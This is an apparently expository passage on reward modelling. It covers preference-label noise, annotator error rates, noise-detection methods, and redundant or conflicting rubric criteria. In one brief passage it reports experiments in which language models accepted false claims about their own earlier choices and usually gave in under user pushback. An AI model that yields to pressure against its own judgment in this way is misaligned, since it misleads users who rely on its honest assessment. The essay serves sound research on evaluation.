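These results are from 2024, and RewardBench has since lost much of its value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the top models exceed 95% on it and that some tasks contain giveaways, such as correct mathematical answers in a different format from wrong ones. Their dataset has 40,476 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. After the same kind of filtering, its kappa is 0.890. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test on which the best earlier model had scored 70.1%. Other datasets are much larger, such as the 26 million curated pairs that Liu and colleagues used.

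HelpSteer3 also shows the risk of changing annotators partway through a project. Scale AI's annotators mostly judged one response clearly better than the other, while those from Translated, which handled the other languages, more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. The researchers could have told which explanation was right if both companies had labelled a few hundred of the same pairs.

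## What wrong labels do to the fitted scores

Even a carefully run project ends up with some wrong labels. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, partly cancel out, and more labels reduce their effect on the fitted scores. But if many annotators misread a rule in the same way, their mistakes push the scores in the same direction, and extra labels from the same people don't help.

### Random slips

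Suppose people approve of 60% of the replies that meet a criterion and 40% of those that don't. The 20-point gap is the evidence that the criterion matters. Now suppose annotators record the opposite of the correct yes-or-no label at random, with probability e = 0.15. They will approve 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57% of the replies that meet the criterion and 43% of the rest, so the gap falls to 14 points. In general,

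measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

because a share 1 − e of the labels shows the true gap and a share e shows its reverse. At e = 0.15, the factor is 0.70.

In a least-squares fit, random labelling errors shrink every weight by the same factor on average, so they don't systematically change which replies score highest. They do make the weights harder to tell from zero, because each weight shrinks while its chance variation stays about the same. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same relative precision, which is about twice as many at e = 0.15 and four times as many at e = 0.25. The shrinkage also matters when the score is added to another reward, because small weights may not outweigh the other reward, as OpenAI found with its hand-set weights.

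A developer can estimate e from double-labelled items. Two annotators with the same error rate and independent errors agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², so

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 74.5%, for example, implies an error rate of 15%.

### How to spend 300 labels

A developer who can collect 300 labels could label 300 items once, or label 100 items three times and take the majority vote. If each annotator mislabels an item with probability e = 0.15, the majority is wrong when two or three annotators are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%. Multiplying the number of items by (1 − 2e)² gives the number of error-free labels that would be as informative.

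| Error rate of one annotator | Error rate of a majority of three | 300 items labelled once | 100 items labelled three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 243 | 97 |
| 15% | 6.1% | 147 | 77 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 48 | 32 |

For fitting weights, labelling more items once is better in every row. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that new items cost nothing, and that no criterion predicts the labels very well. If obtaining an item costs more than about two and a half labels, as it might when an expert has to write it, the triple-labelled set is better at a 15% error rate. The difference also narrows when a criterion predicts the labels well. If people approve of 95% of the replies that meet a criterion and 5% of the others, the single-labelled set is worth about 46 clean labels and the triple-labelled set about 39. The order reverses only when a criterion predicts the correct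 label almost perfectly.

It is still worth labelling each test item several times. If a grader is right 95% of the time and 15% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 81.5%, however many items the test contains. The developer could correct for this by calculation, but the result is sensitive to the assumed error rate. Assuming 12% instead of 15% would put the grader's accuracy at 91%.

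Single labels also waste time when a developer reads through the grader's apparent mistakes to improve its prompt. On 100 replies, this grader would differ from the single labels on 18 or 19, and the label would be wrong in about 14 of those. With majority labels, it would differ on 10 or 11, and the label would be wrong in about 6.

### Errors that annotators share

Mu and colleagues mention that some annotators ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. That number would not have helped users in other countries.

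Suppose annotators choose the reply with the US number 70% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal, although the number is worthless to these users. A Bradley-Terry model will give the number a weight of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 instead of 0. The standard error of that weight is 0.22 with 100 such pairs and 0.02 with 10,000, so more data only makes the wrong weight more precise. Majority voting among three annotators increases the error, because at least two of them will choose the reply with the number in 78% of pairs, which raises the weight to 1.29.

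Measuring agreement won't expose such a shared mistake, but it can help to have people from outside the annotator pool, in this case people who live in other countries, label a sample. The developer then has to change the instruction, for instance by asking for a crisis line that works where the user lives, and relabel the affected replies. Leaving phone numbers out of the rubric isn't enough, because the preference can then inflate the weight of a related criterion, such as encouraging the user to seek help.

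Software bugs can also introduce shared errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 preferences. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Swapped choices

Wu also tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences they record. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

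Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval: 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

The justifications suggest that people often kept some of their original preference. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people described features of the response they had originally chosen. In 21% they described the substitute, and in 35.5% they wrote something too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models classified the justifications, with some manual checking. The page showed one response at a time, which makes a swap harder to notice than when both are visible.

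The 91% result shows that a developer can't verify a label just by asking the annotator to confirm or explain it. A better test is to have the annotator label the same pair again some weeks later, without seeing the earlier answer. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps the annotator's answers in an ordinary project.

Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Removing their written reasoning from the conversation made four models significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a user openly disagreed with their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

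### Swapped training labels

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The table gives the smaller model's results on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the 0% model |
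|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, few developers would notice the fall in accuracy, but the average lead of chosen over rejected responses had already shrunk. The new model also ranked one test pair in nine differently. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, because about 6% of pairs became wrong and 5% became right. Some of the changes may be due to randomness in training.

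Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average lead for the smaller network, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and a model trained on them did no better than random at picking the best of up to 64 responses, as judged by a model trained on the unaltered labels. Its own scores for the responses it picked still rose as it had more to choose from, so rising scores were not evidence of better responses.

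Other datasets can be much more sensitive to wrong labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) also reversed labels at random and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the score from 66.5% to 65.8% for a model trained on HH-RLHF, but from 83.9% to 69.4% for one trained on the more carefully curated Skywork data.

As in these experiments, a small linear model's signal can weaken without lowering its accuracy, because shrinking all the weights equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The thresholds from the experiments don't apply to a linear model, whose weights halve at a 25% error rate by the 1 − 2e rule. Label errors also matter more in small datasets. A dataset of 160,800 pairs has enough labels to average out a 10% error rate, but 200 labels with that error rate are only as informative as 128 clean ones.

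The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest left it largely intact. A linear model should behave quite differently. With one normally distributed criterion and a weak signal, reversing the closest 30% would leave the criterion with 97% of its weight, while reversing the 30% furthest apart would give that weight the wrong sign. Pairs with the largest differences contribute most to a linear model's fit, so a developer with a small model should check those labels first.

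### How noisy public preference data is

Published estimates range from 1% to nearly 50%, partly because researchers measure different things.

| Dataset | Estimate | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab |
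| SHP (votes on Reddit replies) | 47.8% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | 26% | Labels contradicted by a reward model trained on them |
| HH-RLHF | About 24% | Calculated from 63% agreement between annotators and researchers |
| Open datasets in general | 20% to 40% | Range cited from earlier studies |

The first five figures come from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Cleanlab is a program that flags labels that are unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. The figure for HH-RLHF is probably higher than the true error rate. It covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the program checked each response separately. A poor response can be correctly labelled "chosen" if the other one was worse, but a program that checks them separately may flag both labels.

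The 26% comes from *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), which compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of an open reward model trained on them, then used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of each response. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equal in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of those it had ranked incorrectly both times. Many of the contradicted labels may therefore be mistakes, though two language models can share a bias, and the responses in many other pairs differ too little to rank.

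Wu infers from the 63% agreement that 10% to 15% of the labels are wrong. That estimate is too low if both groups make independent errors at the same rate, since the formula for e gives 24%. If the researchers were always right, the annotators' error rate would be 37%. Zhang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% for open datasets. None of these figures can replace a developer's own double-labelled sample.

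### Finding the wrong labels

A method published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979 can do better than a majority vote when several people label each item. It starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator mistakes a "yes" for a "no" and the reverse. It then recalculates the probability that each item's correct label is "yes", giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

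Suppose one annotator has an error rate of 5%, two others have error rates of 30%, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the accurate annotator says "no" and the others say "yes", the odds that the correct label is "yes" are (0.7/0.3)² ÷ (0.95/0.05) = 0.29, so there is a 78% chance that it is "no". A majority vote of the three is wrong 11% of the time. Once the method has learned their error rates, it is wrong 5% of the time.

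The method needs at least three annotators and a fair number of shared items to estimate those rates. It also assumes that annotators err independently and find every item equally hard. If two of three annotators share the hotline mistake, it will rate the third as unreliable even though that person is right. On a hard item, it can reject the label from the one person who understood the item. It is also unsuitable where people legitimately differ in taste, because it treats every difference as an error.

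Confident learning, the technique behind Cleanlab, can find likely label mistakes even when each item has only one label. A developer uses cross-validation to get a classifier's predicted probabilities for each item. The threshold for "lecture" is the average predicted probability of "lecture" among replies that people labelled as lectures. If that average is 0.80 and a reply labelled "not a lecture" gets 0.90, the method flags that label.

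Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab's estimate to decide what share of the data to ignore in training. Their method then ignored the labels that fitted worst with the predicted scores of similar texts. After they reversed some labels in HelpSteer, their method explained 31% of the variance in the test labels, compared with 28% for the best of 15 other methods for noisy labels and 9% for ordinary training. The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar labels, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail when errors follow a pattern. It can also fail when the labels are right. The harmless question about killing a Python process resembles violent requests, so such a filter may discard the boundary cases that a developer sought out.

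A model that filters its own training data also favours labels that match its existing errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two reward models side by side, each selecting the other's training pairs. With 40% of HH-RLHF's labels reversed, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%, compared with 67.6% when one model filtered its own data. But the pairs that were hard to learn included many that people also found hard to judge, and the filter can't distinguish those from mislabelled pairs.

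With a few hundred labels, a developer can have people review the suspicious items instead of deleting them. In a linear model, the items to review first are those with high leverage, which have unusual combinations of verdicts and so a large influence on the weights. If two replies in the dataset meet a criterion, and they differ in no other way from the rest, a two-point mistake in rating one of them moves the criterion's weight by about one point, compared with about 0.04 if 50 replies meet it. A program can refit a small model without each item in turn and list those whose removal changes the weights most.

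A high-leverage item may well be a rare and important case with a correct label. A label that the model predicts badly may also be correct, and may indicate that a criterion is missing. If a person marks down a reply because it is false, and no criterion covers accuracy, the label will look like a mistake. Deleting it would remove the evidence that the rubric is incomplete.

### Unreliable criteria

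Some methods look for criteria on which the grader's verdicts are unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do this without any human labels. Llama 3 70B rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules. The more widely a rule's ratings were spread, the less often the rule picked the response that people preferred. The correlation was −0.93. The method therefore sets each weight in proportion to

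exp(−H / 2)

where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings. A rule whose ratings divide evenly between two values has an entropy of 0.69, and one whose ratings spread evenly over ten values has 2.30, so the first gets 2.2 times the weight of the second.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, this weighting scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the three-point gain came from one of the five tasks. With a different pretrained model, the scores were 83.1% and 77.7%. An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a similar correlation with 20 rules and a smaller grader.

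The correlation can still fail, because entropy measures how spread out the ratings are, not whether they are right. A rule that gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would have perfect accuracy, but also the highest possible entropy on a two-value scale. The method would also reduce the weight of a criterion such as completeness if responses really did vary widely in completeness. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish between responses. Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that a capable grader would rate every response the same, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to doing so when it rated interpretations for coherence.

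Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, published in November, measure reliability more directly by having the grader repeat its judgements. For each prompt, the model in training writes 16 responses, and the grader judges each one five times on every criterion. If q is the probability that a response passes, the reliability of the averaged verdicts is

variance of q between responses / (variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q) / 5)

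If half the responses pass with a probability of 0.9 and half with 0.1, the reliability is 0.90. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the reliability is 0.17, and most of the apparent differences between responses are noise. The method keeps a criterion for that prompt if the probability that its reliability is at least 0.5 is 0.55 or higher, or if there is too little evidence to judge it.

Across five test sets, models trained with this filter scored 3.1 and 3.7 points higher on average than those trained without it. In a blind comparison on 100 medical questions, experts preferred the filtered version's answer 72 times and the other version's nine times. Yin and colleagues also report that the filter raised the grader's agreement with experts on law and finance questions from 72% to 96%, but those figures are hard to reconcile. The unfiltered verdicts were wrong on 28% of items and the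 filter dropped only 15%, so even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, about 13% of all items should still have been wrong, not the 2% they report. Either the verdicts or the expert labels must have differed between the two comparisons.

The filter can discard too much. At a stricter threshold of 0.70, it dropped 26% of the criteria on medical conversations, and the trained model scored 44.6%, compared with 46.2% with no filter. The criteria that a grader judges inconsistently may be the ones that require the most expertise, so the method never drops the criteria with the largest weights. The filter also keeps any criterion that the grader misreads the same way every time. Removing the randomness from the grader's answers made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15 points.

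## What happens when rules overlap or conflict

A rubric can give misleading scores even if every criterion is sensible and the grader applies each one correctly. If several criteria reward the same property, that property has more influence than the written weights suggest. If two criteria conflict, a reply may have to fail one to meet the other.

### How two criteria can be related

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways a rubric can fail. One is redundancy, when two or more criteria evaluate substantially the same requirement, so the rubric rewards or penalises the same behaviour more than once. The paper's remove-one test is to delete a criterion and check whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the allocation of points changes, the criterion was redundant.

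| Relation | Example | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | "Clear writing" and "Writing is easy to understand" | Yes |
| One contains the other | "No false statements" and "No false dates" | Yes |
| Prerequisite | "The code compiles" and "The code passes its tests" | No |
| Correlation | "The data are accurate" and "The calculations are correct" | No |
| Conflict | "Cites its sources" and "Stays under 50 words" | No |

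Logic alone can't distinguish a criterion that contains another from one that has another as a prerequisite, because in both cases meeting the first means meeting the second. Code that passes its tests must compile, just as a reply with no false statements has no false dates. If each criterion is worth one point, either pair sorts replies into three levels. The levels make sense for code, because a program that compiles but fails its tests is closer to working than one that doesn't compile. With the criteria for false statements and false dates, a reply with a false date gets 0 points and a reply whose only mistake is a false name gets 1, although the mistakes may be equally bad. If the developer thinks false dates are worse, as they might for a history timeline, the extra criterion is a reasonable way to penalise them.

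Duplicates with similar wording are easy to find automatically. Aich and colleagues had a language model paraphrase half the criteria in 60 expert-written rubrics. Their measure of similarity between criteria responded to this fault and to none of the seven others they introduced in the same way. But two criteria with quite different wording may get the same verdict on nearly every reply, and a developer has to compare the verdicts to find them.

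### Counting one property several times

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, A, B and C. Reply 1 meets only A and reply 2 meets B and C, so reply 2 wins by 2/3 to 1/3. If the rubric instead states A three times in different words, it has five criteria, and reply 1 wins by 3/5 to 2/5. The repetition raises A's share of the score from 33% to 60%, even though all the criteria still have equal weight.

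Aich and colleagues give the example of an essay rubric that scores clear writing in three different ways, at five points each. If the developer added five points for accuracy, a clear but false essay would still get 15 points out of 20.

Repeating a criterion has one benefit. If the grader makes random mistakes, they partly cancel out when it judges the same property through three paraphrases. But a developer can get the same benefit by asking one question three times and counting the average as one verdict.

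### What overlap does to fitted weights

Fitting the weights to human labels can correct for double counting. If a rubric contains three copies of A, a fit can divide A's proper weight among them, and the scores will come out right. But the labels contain little information about how to divide it. For two criteria with a correlation of r, the variance of each fitted weight grows by the variance inflation factor:

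1 / (1 − r²)

If there are more than two criteria, r² is the share of one criterion's variation that all the others together can predict.

In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. If a developer used both as predictors in a linear score, the variance inflation factor would be 1 / (1 − 0.943²) = 9.0. The standard error of each weight would be three times as large as with uncorrelated ratings, and the developer would need nine times as many labels to get the same precision.

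Suppose the true weights for helpfulness and correctness are both 0.30, and each estimate would have a standard error of 0.10 if the two ratings were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.943 raises the standard error to 0.30, so each fitted weight has about a 16% chance of being negative. A fit might give helpfulness 0.70 and correctness −0.10, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people dislike correct answers.

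The predictions can still be good, because the labels determine the sum of the two weights much better than either weight alone. In this example the sum is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10, while the difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.59. Most replies get similar ratings for helpfulness and correctness, so their scores depend almost entirely on the sum. The score is unreliable for the few replies whose ratings differ, such as a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask.

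When two criteria overlap, a developer who wants readable weights can drop one or report a single weight for the pair. Partial least squares, which AutoMetrics uses, makes weights with reversed signs much less likely, but it gives full weight to each criterion that measures the same property.

### Correlated criteria in practice

Some overlap is likely to remain even after careful editing. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 210 reports by three AI agents. They gave each report 0 to 3 points each for data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution (whether calculations and other operations were correct) and format. A senior consultant had already cut a longer draft to these five criteria, partly to avoid overlap.

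The average correlation between the five scores was still about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 between data integrity and format to 0.74 between data integrity and execution. If every pair had a correlation of 0.60, the variance of each fitted weight would roughly double. Asthana and colleagues suspect that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Some of the correlation may also come from the scorers, because one person gave all five scores for a report and their overall impression could have affected every score.

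The researchers tested whether each criterion mattered by looking at decisions to accept or reject a report. To be accepted, a report had to average at least 2.5 points, have no zeros and pass at least 80% of a separate list of yes-or-no checks. Among the reports that passed enough checks, 12 had exactly one score below 2, and all 12 were rejected. The low score was for execution in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three, and never for analytical rigour or relevance.

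Asthana and colleagues conclude that every criterion contributed something the others did not. The 12 cases support this for three criteria. For the other two, the argument relies on their correlation with acceptance, which a redundant criterion would also have. The 12 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because raising the one weak score to 2 would not always have changed the decision. Of the 42 reports that passed enough checks and had no score below 2, 13 still missed the required average.

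### Settling a conflict

Aich and colleagues define nine failures and don't include conflict between criteria, although their instructions for another failure mention a "Self-Contradictory" label. The criteria "Cites its sources" and "Stays under 50 words" can conflict because a few full citations can use up most of the 50 words. If both have a weight of 1, a long reply with sources and a short reply without them each get one point from these criteria, so the rest of the rubric decides between them.

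| Method | In this example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sources count 2 and brevity counts 1 | Other criteria can still outweigh the sources |
| Priority order | Compare sources first, and length only if they tie | Large differences lower in the order may count for nothing |
| Gate | A reply without sources scores 0 | One wrong verdict destroys the score |
| Condition of use | Require sources for medical questions, and brevity when the user asks for it | Both conditions can apply at once |

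Weights can imitate a priority order if every verdict is yes or no and each weight is larger than the sum of the lower ones, as with 4, 2 and 1. This fails when the verdicts are probabilities. A strict priority order also works badly with them, because a difference of 0.01 on the top criterion would decide the comparison. Lyu and Rahmani avoid this problem by ranking five discrete verdicts.

A gate prevents a reply from making up for a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. Aich and colleagues calculated that, across their 60 rubrics, a reply that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight could keep 95% of its score on average. GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles, decided which criteria were essential, so the exact figure depends on its classifications. But any rubric with many small weights will have this problem.

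Gates also magnify grader errors. If a rubric has five gates and the grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing a good reply on each one, 14% of good replies will score 0. The consulting benchmark has a similar rule that makes the whole score zero if any criterion gets a zero. The rule changed no acceptance decisions, because all 57 reports it applied to would also have failed the other requirements. But it lowered the average score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 50.2 to 38.5 out of 100, while barely changing the average for OpenAI's o3.

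Some criteria are right in one situation and wrong in another, such as OpenAI's criterion about encouraging the user to seek professional help. The developer can specify when such a criterion applies, but the grader or another model then has to recognise the situation and may get it wrong. Two conditions can also hold at once, as when a user asks a medical question and wants a short answer, so the developer still needs a priority order or weights for that case. Sometimes rewriting a criterion removes the conflict, as with "Stays under 50 words, not counting sources".

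### Merging and the case for repetition

The simplest way to handle duplicate criteria is to merge them, but merging criteria that are only related loses information. If "clear", "accurate" and "cites its sources" become one yes-or-no criterion, an accurate, well-sourced reply with clumsy prose scores the same as one that fails on all three. A quality measure can improve despite this loss. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the average relevance of the criteria to the task rose because each broader criterion covered more of the task. A developer who tried to maximise average relevance would therefore end up with merged criteria.

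In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue against merging some near-duplicate criteria. They have a language model write criteria as a user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist, and weight them from 1 to 3 in each role. The method then puts all the criteria in one list and deletes only exact repeats. Fu and colleagues reason that if similar criteria appear independently under several roles, the criterion may be important, and merging would take away influence it deserves.

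They tested this by having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with one correct and one subtly wrong answer, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 56.9% to 43.7%. Across the models and both tests, the loss was between 5 and 15 points. The experiment shows that this kind of clean-up can greatly reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that the overlapping criteria were useful, because the language model removed conflicting criteria in the same step and may have discarded good ones by mistake.

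Another of their comparisons suggests that repetition was not the main benefit. They ran an ordinary prompt five times, which should also produce many near-repeats, and treated the results in the same way. With Qwen2.5-3B as the grader, the criteria from these runs scored 43.9% on RewardBench 2, while the criteria from five roles scored 51.2%. The roles probably helped by covering more aspects of a good answer.

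The five roles are also one model with five prompts, so their agreement is not independent. In general, m opinions with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the roles' choices had a correlation of 0.6, five roles would be worth about one and a half.

Agreement among five people with different jobs would be better evidence of importance. Even then, the developer doesn't need to leave the repeats in the rubric. They can merge the duplicates, ask each person whether the remaining criterion is essential, and use the votes to set its weight. Aich and colleagues use a formula for such votes that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975:

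content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

With N = 5 experts, four votes give 0.6 and one vote gives −0.6. This makes the emphasis a number that anyone can question, whereas in a long list it depends on how often someone happened to restate a point. Aich and colleagues compared the ratios from their simulated experts with the written weights of 48 rubrics. The average correlation was only 0.20, and in 10 rubrics it was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to have larger weights. Because GPT-5.5 simulated the experts, some of those disagreements may be its mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

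### Choosing a few rules for each comparison

Instead of merging rules, a developer can keep a large pool and apply only a few to each case. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and kept 100 that differed as much as possible in meaning. For each pair of responses, A and B, they looked for the five rules with the highest values of

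|rating of A − rating of B| + γ × (similarity of the rule to the prompt)

The first term favours rules that separate the two responses, and the second favours rules that suit the topic. The response with the higher average rating on the five rules became the preferred one.

A reward model trained on about 1,000 pairs labelled this way scored 95.1% on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 93.9% using all 100 rules and 93.3% using five random rules. The lead over all 100 rules is about nine of the 740 test pairs. Most of the gain came from questions that a model should refuse. On harmless prompts with alarming words, selecting rules scored 93.2%, while using all 100 scored 95.6%. Selection therefore made the reward model somewhat more inclined to favour refusals.

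Selecting rules saves work only after a large initial effort. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the rules. They created its training data by having Llama 3 70B rate responses from six models to about 5,000 prompts on all 100 rules, for a total of roughly three million ratings.

The formula also doesn't prevent double counting, because it values each rule separately. If a rule and its paraphrase both show a large gap, the method will choose both, so it relies on the earlier step that removed similar rules from the pool. Auto-Rubric's coding rate accounts for the rules already chosen, but it compares only their wording. A large gap between two ratings can also come from a grader's mistake, and a method that favours large gaps is especially likely to select rules that were graded wrongly.

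### Estimating how much each rule adds

A label model keeps all the rules and estimates how much to trust each one. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues used one in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) to combine labelling functions. Each function is a short program that compares two responses on one simple property and either chooses a response or abstains. On MT-Bench, a small set of human comparisons, a function that chose the longer response decided 95% of pairs and was right 70% of the time. A function that chose the response with less varied vocabulary decided 62% of pairs and was also right 62% of the time.

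These two functions overlap because the second divides the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer and repeats more words. Suppose both functions choose the same response. If their errors were independent, the odds in its favour would be (0.70/0.30) × (0.62/0.38) = 3.8, a probability of 79%. If the vocabulary function just repeated the length function's choice, the probability would still be 70%. A label model can estimate the functions' accuracies and correlations from the pattern of their agreements, and so avoid counting the same evidence twice.

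Hauptvogel and colleagues used the combined functions to label more pairs for training reward models. This helped when they had few original labels, and helped less as the number of original labels grew. Simple functions may also contribute little. On HH-RLHF, the length function was right only 52% of the time. Functions that share a mistake can also mislead a label model, just as annotators who share a mistake can mislead Dawid and Skene's method.

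Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats criteria like exam questions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. A reply of quality z meets the criterion with probability

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a reply, combined with an initial assumption that most replies are close to average. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and the verdicts collected during training keep it up to date.

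Suppose two criteria both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 1.5 and the second 0.3. One reply meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the second. If both criteria are worth the same number of points, the replies tie. Under item response theory, if quality has a standard deviation of 1, their estimated qualities are 0.41 and −0.41, because the first criterion is much more informative about quality.

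The method can still double-count overlapping criteria, because it assumes that verdicts are independent once the quality of the reply is known. Meeting one criterion with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 gives a quality estimate of 0.51. If the rubric states that criterion three times, the estimate rises to 0.94 with no new evidence. Yazdani and colleagues tested the independence assumption on real rubrics and found that estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, but criteria with very similar wording were still redundant more often than expected by chance. Conflicting criteria break another assumption, that a better reply is more likely to meet every criterion. If a rubric asks for both sources and brevity, a separate score for each would work better.

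In training, this reward raised the share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met by an average of 1.7 percentage points compared with adding up points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, and each result comes from a single training run. The clearer benefit is that the method can reduce the number of checks by choosing criteria based on how informative each verdict would be about the current replies. With half the criteria checked, Qwen3.5-4B did about as well as it had when points were added up across the full rubric.

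### Unequal score ranges

Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence even when they don't overlap, as apology and civility did in the earlier example. The obvious remedy seems to be to rescale each criterion so that meeting it always adds the same amount to the score.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports that this rescaling made the rankings worse, even though the researchers used the correct labels to calculate the scales. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of reply groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling enlarges the grader's random errors along with its useful signal. In the earlier example, where an apology raised the grader's score by 0.8 and civility raised it by 0.2, rescaling would multiply errors on civility by 5 and errors on apologies by only 1.25, so the criterion that the grader judges least decisively would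 add the most noise.

Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each group of replies, the paper's method divides all the scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that one, so a single criterion can't separate two replies by more than the distance between the medians. This raised Mistral-7B's result to 77.2% and needed no labels. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger grader, the gain on the same data was only half a point, but on a harder dataset the result rose from 37.0% to 42.1%.

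The researchers also compared equal weights with the importance weights supplied with the data. The supplied weights lowered the share of correct orderings in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labelled examples raised it in nine, perhaps by compensating for the grader's uneven scores. The result is weak evidence against the supplied weights, because the study defines the correct order by the number of criteria each reply meets. That definition assumes every criterion is equally important, so if a rubric states A three times, it is correct to count A three times.

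## How much of such a model can be inspected

A person can find a repeated criterion by reading the rubric, but can't find the same fault in the parameters of a conventional reward model. This is the usual argument for readable scoring models, and it holds better for the criteria than for the weights or the grader.

Criteria are the easiest part to check, but a missing criterion is harder to notice than a bad one. Asking people what they care about may not reveal it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot responses. Response length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Weights fitted to the first turn of the conversations correctly predicted 54.8% of 17,908 later choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Each later choice was between two responses from the same model,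 and these responses may have differed little.

Weights show a model's trade-offs only if the verdicts are on comparable scales and the criteria don't overlap much.

### Rudin's case and Lipton's objection

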